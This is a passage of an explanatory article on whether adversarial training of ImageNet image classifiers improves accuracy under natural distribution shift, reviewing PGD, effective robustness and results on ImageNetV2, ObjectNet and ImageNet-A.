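# Does adversarial training help image classifiers under natural distribution shift?

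## What do adversarial training, natural distribution shift and effective robustness mean?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "teapot". Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks, functions with millions of parameters, which are numbers set by training on labelled examples. For more than a decade, researchers have usually trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 photographs for testing, called the validation set. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of validation photographs it labels correctly. ResNet-50, a mid-sized network that researchers use as a common reference point, has a clean accuracy of about 76%.

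Clean accuracy overstates how well an ImageNet classifier will do in at least two situations. In the first, someone deliberately alters a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier's answer changes. In the second, the photographs are unaltered but come from a different place, time or collection process than ImageNet's, and accuracy drops. Adversarial training is the standard defence against deliberate alterations. Whether it also helps with unaltered photographs from new sources is an empirical question, and answering it requires some definitions and a way to measure robustness.

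### Adversarial examples and the lp ball

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation, δ, is a second list of the same length that an attacker adds to the first to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, explains that most networks keep their answer under random noise, even quite strong noise, yet for virtually any photograph some tiny, specific perturbation changes the label.

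"Tiny" needs a measure, and the usual one is the lp norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, the lp norm is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit, written l∞, the norm is the largest change to any single entry. The lp ball of radius ε around a photograph x contains every x + δ where the norm of δ is at most ε, so ε limits how much an attacker can change the photograph.

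Two budgets are common in the ImageNet literature, an l∞ budget of 4/255 and an l2 budget of 3. Colour values on a screen run from 0 to 255, so the l∞ budget lets the attacker change all 150,528 entries by up to four steps each. The l2 budget limits the combined change across all entries. It lets the attacker change every entry by about two steps, or turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

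A classifier's lp-norm robustness is its accuracy when an attacker can replace each test photograph with the worst point in the lp-norm ball around it. Nobody can search that ball exhaustively for a large network, so researchers run a strong attack and report the classifier's accuracy under it. The published figure can therefore overestimate the true robustness but not underestimate it.

### The training objective and one step of PGD

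Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary move each photograph inside its ball before the training procedure computes the loss. The objective then has two layers:

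$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to the image that raises the loss most for the current parameters. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. The label stays the same because the method assumes that no change inside the ball alters what the image shows. At ε = 0 the objective is the same as in ordinary training, and a larger ε allows larger changes.

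The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the following step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the l∞ budget is 4/255, the step size α is 1/255, and one red value in the picture starts at 120. The gradient (the ∇ term) gives, for each entry in the picture, how the loss would change if that entry were raised slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change. If raising the red value would raise the loss, the value goes to 121, and all the other entries move one step up or down at the same time, according to their own signs. The program then computes a new gradient on the altered picture and repeats the step. After four steps in the same direction, the red value is 124, the edge of the ball. A fifth step would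 take it to 125, but the projection Π moves any entry outside the ball to the nearest allowed value, here 124. If the sign had reversed at the fifth step, the value would have gone to 123 and needed no correction. For an l2 ball, each step has a fixed length and follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε.

After these steps, the training procedure computes the loss on the altered photograph with its original label and adjusts θ to lower it, as in ordinary training. Each PGD step needs one extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as training with none. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

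PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, but experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that it comes close. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, though they grant that isolated worse points may exist. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

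If the inner loss is small for a photograph, no allowed change to that photograph will fool the network, but this guarantee does not extend to pictures outside the ball.

### Natural and synthetic shift

A distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic when somebody made the test images by modifying existing ones to test robustness. Examples include added noise, blur, simulated fog, heavy JPEG compression and adversarial perturbations. A shift is natural when the test images are all unmodified, even if they show something unusual, such as a photograph of an embroidered lighthouse. Much robustness research relies on synthetic shifts because they are easy to produce and exactly defined. Natural shifts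 are harder to collect, and nobody can specify precisely what has changed.

Seven natural test sets carry most of the evidence:

- ImageNetV2 is the mildest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's own collecting procedure, with Flickr uploads from a similar period and the original labelling instructions, and ended up with 10,000 new photographs. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on them.
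- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took in their own homes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), told them which object to use and randomised its rotation, its background and the camera's viewpoint. Of its 313 classes 113 overlap with ImageNet, and on those the authors report a drop of 40–45%.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 models got them wrong. For dragonflies they started from 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 left after the filter, and chose 80 by hand from a shortlist. Despite the paper's title nobody changed a pixel, and the authors put human accuracy on the set at about 90%.
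- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, origami, tattoos, embroidery) of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered mainly from Flickr. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to accept photographs only, so pictures of this sort are largely missing from the training data.
- ImageNet-Sketch does something similar with drawings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected sketch-like images to match the ImageNet validation set in classes and in size.
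- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust come from video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked 1,109 and 2,030 "anchor" frames and attached to each the frames up to ten places before or after it, about 0.3 seconds either way. Human reviewers then discarded every neighbour that did not look like its anchor.

The video sets need a scoring rule of their own, which Shankar and colleagues call pm-k accuracy. For N anchor frames, with N_k(a) the set of approved neighbours within k frames of anchor a,

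$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}k} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{b \in N_k(a_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(b) \neq y_i]$$

The indicator is 1 when the classifier f mislabels frame b, so one mislabelled frame in a set of twenty makes the whole set count as an error. Taori and colleagues use the videos in two ways. They compare accuracy on the anchor frames alone with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, as with any other new dataset. They also compare accuracy on the anchors with accuracy on the worst neighbour, which they call a consistency shift. The two comparisons can give very different results for the same model.

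A drop in accuracy counts against a classifier only if the new test is fair. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted their main comparison to test sets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly, so an ideal classifier should lose little or no accuracy on them. Where a set covers only some ImageNet classes, they measured clean accuracy on those same classes. ObjectNet is a partial exception because a critic has raised possible problems with its labels, but the critic found that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them.

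### Why lp robustness might have helped

To a person, the two failures look like the same fault, because in both the classifier changes its answer over something the person would not notice or would disregard.

The resemblance is closest for video. Shankar and colleagues point out that replacing the neighbouring frames in the pm-k formula with all the images in an lp ball around the anchor would give exactly adversarial robustness. Both metrics measure worst-case accuracy over a set of similar-looking images. A network that has learned to keep its prediction the same across one set might well do so across the other.

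Adversarial training might also help by changing which features networks rely on. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person would look at the shell and feet, but a network can predict the label fairly well from the background alone, because sea turtles mostly appear in the sea and tortoises on land. That shortcut fails on a photograph of a tortoise in the water. They add that convolutional networks, the dominant type at the time, rely on fine texture more than people do. Hendrycks and colleagues, looking through tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, found networks that associated wood with nails and feeders with hummingbirds. If adversarial perturbations work by altering faint patterns of this general kind, then training against them should make networks rely less on those patterns and more on shape and large-scale structure, which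 are still present in a new photograph and even in a sketch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report studies suggesting that the internal representations of robust networks are closer to human intuition, though they say this is still to be confirmed.

An lp ball of the usual size is very small compared with the difference between two real photographs, which was an obvious reason from the start to doubt that adversarial training would help under natural distribution shift. A second photograph of the same dog, taken one step to the left, differs from the first in most of its 150,528 pixel values, many of them by far more than 4/255. A perturbation limited to 4/255 also cannot remove the sea from behind a turtle. Any benefit on new photographs would therefore have to be a side effect of the training, and in Taori and colleagues' comparison of 204 ImageNet models, that benefit was mostly absent or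 small.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

The natural way to check would be to run two classifiers on a shifted test set and see which one scores higher. The trouble is that shifted accuracy depends heavily on clean accuracy. When Recht and colleagues ranked their ImageNet models on the old test set and again on ImageNetV2, the order hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

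$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Anything that raises clean accuracy will therefore tend to raise shifted accuracy too, even if it isn't related to robustness. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which by itself tends to lower shifted accuracy.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. It seems wrong to call the second model more robust when its lead may come entirely from being better on ordinary photographs. Clean accuracy is a confounder here, just as age confounds a comparison of death rates between two towns.

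Their remedy is to ask what shifted accuracy one should expect from a model's clean accuracy, and to score the model against that. The expectation comes from 78 standard models, meaning models that trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set and had no special robustness method. The fit is a straight line, but on transformed axes. The transform is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

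$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20. That fits the common view that halving a small error rate is a bigger achievement than gaining five points in the middle of the range. Taori and colleagues chose the transform mainly because it gave the best linear fits. It also keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, whereas Recht and colleagues' untransformed line would predict a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on the original test.

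Write m for the slope of the fitted line and c for its intercept. The baseline β, which gives the expected shifted accuracy for a clean accuracy x, is then

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(m \cdot \mathrm{logit}(x) + c\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This curve is the accuracy trend, and every shifted test set has its own. With acc₁ for clean and acc₂ for shifted accuracy, the effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below the trend:

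$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Relative robustness compares a model f′, which has had some robustness method applied to it, with the same model f without the method:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose the trend has slope 1 and intercept −0.5 on the logit scale. This is fairly close to the real ImageNetV2, where Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model they tested. Those are falls of 0.50 and 0.62 in logits. A standard model with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.65, or 65.8% expected accuracy under shift, and we suppose the model scores exactly that. Adversarial training of the same network lowers clean accuracy to 62%, a realistic figure for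 a ResNet-50 at an l∞ budget of 4/255. Its clean logit is 0.49, so the trend predicts a shifted logit of −0.01, or 49.7% accuracy. Suppose it actually scores 50.3%. The table adds two other imaginary modifications of the 76% model.

| Illustrative model | Clean accuracy | Trend predicts | Accuracy under shift | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 0 | n/a |
| Adversarially trained | 62% | 49.7% | 50.3% | +0.6 | −15.5 |
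| Better architecture | 78% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0 | +2.5 |
| Useful robustness method | 76% | 65.8% | 69.0% | +3.2 | +3.2 |

The adversarially trained model sits above the trend, so judged by ρ alone it looks like a small success. But it misclassifies 15.5 more photographs in every hundred than the original model. The better architecture classifies more photographs correctly under shift, but no more than its clean accuracy predicts, so there is no reason to credit it with robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to have both ρ and τ above zero.

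The plain drop in accuracy, which many papers report, can also mislead. The adversarially trained model loses 11.7 points under shift and the standard one loses 10.2, so the standard model looks more robust, but the adversarially trained model is the one whose accuracy under shift is higher than the trend predicts. On a logit line, the expected loss in points is largest for models of middling accuracy. Applied to Taori and colleagues' pair, the same invented trend gives the 80% model a ρ of +4.2 and the 90% model a ρ of −8.5, which agrees with the intuition that the first is more robust.

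A value of ρ is more reliable when the trend line fits the standard models closely. In Taori and colleagues' data, these models' clean accuracy explains practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames (0.95 for both). It explains less on the YTBB-Robust anchors (0.83), whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. No single line fits ImageNet-A. Because its makers removed everything a ResNet-50 could recognise, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted the two ranges separately. The size of the test set also matters. Recht and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 photographs a 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way, so a ρ of +0.6 on a set the size of ImageNetV2 would be hard to tell from zero.

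The size of the shift matters for τ. In the invented example, the adversarially trained model would need more than 65.8% accuracy under shift to be the better choice, which is higher than its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The shift lowers accuracy by only 10 points, so no plausible gain in robustness makes up for the 14 points lost to adversarial training. Under a harsher shift, a method could lose more clean accuracy and still be more accurate than the ordinary model on the shifted images. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' error rates show that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of normal photographs in the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, but only 36.1% of the renditions.

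## Where do adversarially trained ImageNet models fall on the accuracy trend?

Adversarially trained ImageNet models fall almost exactly on the accuracy trend for ImageNetV2, and nothing suggests that they rise above it on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. The evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, whose study framed the question in terms of this trend. Because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, a model that stays on the trend also classifies fewer of the new photographs correctly than a standardly trained one. A ResNet-50 trained at an l∞ budget of 4/255 loses about 13 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2.

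### What the testbed contains

Taori and colleagues took most of their 204 models from other groups' public releases and trained about two dozen ResNet-50 variants themselves. They ran the models under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions, and describe the collection as 100 times the size of earlier comparisons. They count 78 standard models, 86 that use a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. These add up to only 194, but the appendix's model list labels 88 networks as standard, which accounts for the missing ten.

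The natural tests are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the two video sets. Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic: 38 variants of noise, blur, weather and compression at several severities, a version of ImageNet in different artistic styles, and four PGD attacks of 100 steps each. The attacks use l∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, which make them weaker than attacks at the budgets usually used in training. To save computation, most models were attacked on only a tenth of the validation photographs.

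Thirteen of the 86 robustness models use adversarial training in the full sense. (Nine more, the AdvProp networks, also train on clean images and keep their clean accuracy, so they belong with weak adversarial training.) The thirteen come from four groups:

- Engstrom and colleagues released three ResNet-50s, trained at an l2 budget of 3 and at l∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.
- Shafahi and colleagues contributed a ResNet-50 with "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by using each backward pass twice, once to update the perturbation and once to update the network.
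- Xie and colleagues trained larger networks, two ResNet-152s and a ResNeXt-101. One of the ResNet-152s has adversarial training alone. The other two networks also have denoising blocks, which are layers that smooth the network's intermediate feature maps.
- Salman and colleagues trained six ResNet-50s for randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over the network's answers to many noisy copies of a photograph. Their training images carry random noise and an adversarial perturbation together. The six networks cover three noise levels (standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and two ways of finding the perturbation.

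### Their position on ImageNetV2

The table gives Taori and colleagues' figures for twelve of these networks, with an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. Accuracy under attack is the average over the four PGD attacks, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 21% | −0.77 |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks | 68.33% | 41% | −0.11 |
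| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 0.25, two-step attack | 67.87% | 63% | −0.31 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.32% | 39% | +0.38 |
| ResNet-50, l∞ 4/255 | 62.42% | 60% | +0.53 |
| ResNet-152 without denoising blocks | 62.34% | 38% | +0.58 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 0.5, two-step attack | 62.19% | 59% | −0.04 |
| ResNet-50, "free" training | 60.49% | 57% | −0.03 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 0.25, one-step PGD | 60.47% | 58% | −0.45 |
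| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 0.5, one-step PGD | 54.66% | 53% | −0.31 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 1.0, two-step attack | 51.87% | 51% | +0.23 |
| ResNet-50, l∞ 8/255 | 47.91% | 47% | +1.35 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, noise 1.0, one-step PGD | 44.28% | 44% | +0.20 |

The attacks lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 55 points and that of Engstrom and colleagues' two l∞ networks by about two points or less, so the training worked as intended. On ImageNetV2, six of the twelve networks lie above the trend and six below, and their average ρ is +0.17.

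Eleven of the twelve values are also smaller than the sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way on ImageNetV2. The exception is the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255, which is 1.35 points above the trend, or about 135 more photographs classified correctly than predicted. Taori and colleagues plot wider 99.5% intervals, which extend about 1.4 points either way at this model's accuracy, so its value is close to the limit.

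Standard models scatter around the trend as widely as adversarially trained ones. GoogLeNet, a 2014 architecture, has a ρ of +1.01, higher than all but one of the adversarially trained networks, while a wide ResNet-101 has −0.87. The testbed also contains four standard ResNet-50s trained separately on the same ImageNet photographs, with ρ values of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. Adversarial training at 4/255 therefore improves ρ by between 0.2 and 1.3 points, depending on which of the four is the baseline.

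The loss in relative robustness is much larger than any of this. A line on logit axes through AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested roughly approximates the trend. Adding the ρ values to this line gives estimated ImageNetV2 accuracies of about 63% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 50% for the 4/255 network and 38% for the 8/255 network, so τ is roughly −13 and −25 percentage points for the two adversarially trained networks. The 4/255 network correctly classifies 53 more photographs than the trend predicts, but about 1,300 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50. The 8/255 network does worse on ImageNetV2 than AlexNet.

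The trend could be wrong at the low accuracies of adversarially trained models, because Taori and colleagues fitted it mostly to much more accurate networks. Only seven standard models in their accuracy table score below 68.33%, the clean accuracy of the best adversarially trained network. The weakest of the seven, AlexNet, scores 56.52%. Four of the thirteen adversarially trained networks score lower than that, so the trend's predictions for them are extrapolations.

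One of their side experiments suggests that the extrapolation is sound. They trained ResNet-50s on random subsets of ImageNet, from one half down to one thirty-second of the images. Clean accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not change. Evidently, a network can become much less accurate for a reason unrelated to robustness and still stay on the trend.

The +1.35 is harder to credit to adversarial training in particular because several ResNet-50s trained on distorted images also have low clean accuracy and a similar ρ: +1.40 for one trained only on stylised images, +1.49 for one trained on motion blur, and +1.30 for one trained on defocus blur, whose clean accuracy is just 31.9%. However, ρ does rise with the strength of training in each family that has several strengths: from +0.53 to +1.35 between the two l∞ budgets, and from −0.31 to −0.04 to +0.23 across the noise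 levels of the smoothed networks with the two-step attack. Adversarial training may therefore have a small real effect. But doubling the l∞ budget raises ρ by 0.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points, so it isn't a worthwhile way to improve accuracy on new photographs.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Taori and colleagues agreed that a robustness measure should control for clean accuracy but saw no demonstration that a straight line on logit axes is the best way to do it. Another accepted this point but replied that the line predicts very well on every benchmark except ImageNet-A. The objection has some force for adversarial training because the standard models with low accuracy are mostly small or old networks that could not do better, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a capable network whose training traded accuracy for adversarial robustness. It isn't obvious that its accuracy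 under distribution shift should be predicted from models like AlexNet. Relative robustness, τ, avoids this problem because it doesn't use a trend line, and it is strongly negative for adversarially trained models.

The reviewer also noticed that the paper has no rule for choosing the baseline in τ. The choice is obvious for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but not for Xie and colleagues' ResNeXt-101, which has denoising blocks added to its architecture as well as adversarial training. The effect of the blocks is easier to see by comparing their two ResNet-152s, since both are adversarially trained. The one with denoising blocks has clean accuracy three points higher and ρ 0.2 lower.

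### Whether ImageNetV2 is the right test

ImageNetV2 is the only natural shift for which the paper tabulates ρ model by model, and it is a mild one. The largest ρ in that table, across all kinds of models, is +2.09, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes. Training on much more data is the main exception to the paper's negative findings, but its gains are small and uneven. Since even the best model gains only about two points on ImageNetV2, there is little room for adversarial training to show a benefit.

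One reviewer of Taori and colleagues argued that almost all of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 is an artefact of how its makers replicated the original selection of photographs. The argument comes from a 2020 analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who estimated the real drop at less than 3.6 points, according to Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet-A paper. Taori and colleagues replied that, in an experiment, people labelled the old and new photographs about equally well, which would mean that the classifiers cause the extra errors. The reviewer said this changed their view of the gap but still wanted ObjectNet as the leading example, because its design is so different and its results correlate least with those on other benchmarks.

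ObjectNet seems a better test than ImageNetV2 for adversarial training too. If the ImageNetV2 photographs are just a little harder than the originals, falling on the trend means only that a model loses accuracy on harder photographs at the usual rate. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet by design, so a network that had learned to rely on better features would have more chance to benefit from them.

For ObjectNet, however, Taori and colleagues give plots and correlations but no list of values. Among the ResNet-50 variants, they find that only models trained on more data have consistently positive ρ and τ across ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and the video anchor frames. Some adversarially trained networks rise above the trend on one of the video sets, but they report no such exception on ObjectNet. Readers can recompute the individual values using the public *imagenet testbed* repository, which contains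 the evaluation code and the data behind the paper's results.

### Whether robustness to attacks predicts robustness to new photographs

Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to attacks predicts natural robustness across all the models outside the standard group. They computed each model's ρ on the natural test sets and its ρ under attack, which they measured against a trend for standard models' accuracy on attacked images. If lp robustness carried over to natural shifts, models with a high ρ under attack would tend to have a high ρ on the natural test sets too.

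Pearson's r is the usual measure of a linear trend. It is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line and about 0 when there is no linear relation. The paper gives the coefficients both beside its scatter plots and in a longer table. The two versions differ by up to 0.07. The authors do not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

| Natural test set | r with ρ under PGD attack (plots / table) | r with ρ under image corruptions (plots / table) |
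|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 / −0.04 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 / −0.19 | −0.01 / 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| ImageNet-A | n/a / −0.12 | n/a / 0.02 |

Robustness to attacks is uncorrelated with robustness to the shift on ImageNetV2 and weakly negatively correlated with it on ObjectNet. On the video anchors the correlation is positive (r = 0.30 or 0.36), but robustness to attacks accounts for only 9 to 13% of the variation between models in robustness to the shift. The test sets are also small, so each model's accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust has a 95% margin of error of nearly three percentage points.

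A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether averaging over many synthetic tests might hide one that does predict natural robustness. The longer table lists the four attacks separately. Their correlations are between −0.05 and +0.01 for ImageNetV2 and between −0.23 and −0.01 for ObjectNet.

These correlations are weaker evidence about adversarial training than the positions of the thirteen networks, partly because the pool mixes very different interventions. For example, the ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs have a ρ of about +1.5 on ImageNetV2 but do poorly under attack, with around 24% accuracy for the two largest. They lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. Sampling error in ρ also pushes any correlation towards zero, and on ImageNetV2 that error is about as large as most of the differences between models.

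Even a high correlation between synthetic and natural robustness would not show that training on synthetic shifts helps with natural ones. Brightness is the synthetic test that correlates best with ImageNetV2, with r as high as 0.56. Yet a ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on brightened images has a ρ of −0.28, close to the −0.36 of the matching ResNet-50 trained without them. Taori and colleagues also conclude that such correlations are not necessarily causal. Robustness to brightness changes may accompany something else that helps, such as a larger and more varied training set.

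The testbed also provides evidence about lp robustness achieved without adversarial training. Cohen and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s for randomised smoothing, using only random noise. Under the four weak PGD attacks, these networks keep 52 to 64% accuracy, about as much as the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They also fall on the accuracy trend, with ρ on ImageNetV2 between +0.04 and +0.28.

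### ImageNet-A and its knee

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered candidate images for ImageNet-A with two ResNet-50s, one fine-tuned on the dataset's 200 classes and one trained normally on ImageNet and restricted to those classes. They ran both networks on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could occur, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, and picked clear images by hand.

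Because of this filter, the accuracy trend bends at ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee". To the left of the knee, scores stay near the chance level of 0.5%. A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17% and AlexNet scores 1.77%, a gap of only 0.4 points, although their clean accuracies differ by some 20 points. To the right of the knee, scores rise by at least eight points for each additional point of ImageNet accuracy.

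A model weaker than ResNet-50 tends to fail where ResNet-50 fails. A somewhat stronger model begins to correctly classify the photographs that were slightly too hard for ResNet-50. Because the filter removed all the easier photographs, each modest improvement in the model produces a large gain in accuracy. Taori and colleagues cite a similar case, a filtered language test called SWAG. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

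All thirteen adversarially trained networks have clean accuracy well below ResNet-50's 76%, so they fall on the flat part of the curve. Taori and colleagues report that robustness methods have little effect on ImageNet-A accuracy once they account for the knee in the curve, and they find no correlation with robustness to attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues had trained with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training. It classified 126 of 7,500 photographs correctly (1.68%), against 163 (2.17%) for the ordinary ResNet-50, and scored slightly below AlexNet. Among the other training methods they tried, training on stylised images raised accuracy by 0.13 points, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, did best at 7.3%.

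A score this close to zero is evidence against a large benefit from adversarial training, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If adversarial training made a network with 62% clean accuracy behave under shift like one with 70%, both would still score one or two per cent on ImageNet-A. A large benefit would have raised the score noticeably, because people can recognise these photographs and nothing in the filter stops a network with mediocre clean accuracy from doing so too. Many of the errors that ImageNet-A's makers describe come from reliance on colour, texture or background, which adversarial training was supposed to reduce. If it had reduced that reliance much, the network should have classified more than 126 of the 7,500 images correctly.

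A reviewer asked what to do if a single line doesn't fit a future dataset, as happens with ImageNet-A. The paper gives no general rule. The most favourable reviewer found this acceptable and even useful, since a dataset that the usual line doesn't fit is probably worth a closer look. The choice of line makes little difference for adversarially trained networks, because ρ on the flat part is close to zero in any case.

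### The shifts outside the comparison

In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They found that gains on artificial robustness benchmarks can carry over to real-world shifts, and that artificial data augmentation can help, contrary to earlier claims. They compared their work with an early version of the testbed study, among others. Their new datasets varied image style, blurriness, geographic location and camera operation.

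Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the new augmentation method, DeepAugment, to their testbed. DeepAugment makes training images by passing photographs through an image-to-image network whose weights and activations have been distorted. It produced a large ρ on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Both groups can therefore be right, and much of the dispute is about which shifts to count. Adversarially trained networks show a similar split, since they rise above the trend on renditions, sketches and neighbouring video frames.

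The reviewer who wanted ObjectNet at the front also asked for a more specific account of what the paper tested. The reviewer described it as shifts to ImageNet-like images, as distinct from drawings, night scenes or photographs taken in bad weather. That is a good description, and the negative result for adversarial training is best read with it in mind. Taori and colleagues concede that they cover only a few of the possible shifts and did not test photographs from different countries or demographic groups.

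Another reviewer objected to basing the study on ImageNet, because a carefully curated dataset limits the natural variation that a shift can introduce. The favourable reviewer replied that ImageNet was the standard choice in the field, which is true but does not answer the objection. All 204 models were built to recognise ImageNet's classes and every natural test set uses its labels, so the study does not show how adversarial training would affect a classifier of medical scans or satellite pictures.

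## Does the result hold in later benchmarks and for larger models?

The result holds for the larger and more accurate networks that appeared after Taori and colleagues' testbed. On ImageNetV2, adversarially trained networks with clean accuracies of up to 79% score almost exactly what the accuracy trend predicts. On ObjectNet, they fall on or slightly below the trend. Much of this evidence comes from recalculating published tables, because the largest later ImageNet benchmark compares adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same design without adjusting for clean accuracy.

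Later work also measures accuracy under attack on shifted data, which is easy to confuse with clean accuracy under shift. Clean accuracy under shift is the share of new, unaltered photographs that a network labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it labels correctly after an attacker has perturbed each new photograph inside an lp ball. Adversarial training greatly raises accuracy under attack on both old and new photographs, so a claim that it improves "out-of-distribution robustness" can be true for attacked photographs even if it is false for unaltered ones.

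### The accuracy trend on more datasets

One objection to the 2020 testbed was that it used only ImageNet's classes. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the accuracy trend appears beyond those classes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on data from the training source, transforming both with the probit function, which behaves much like the logit.

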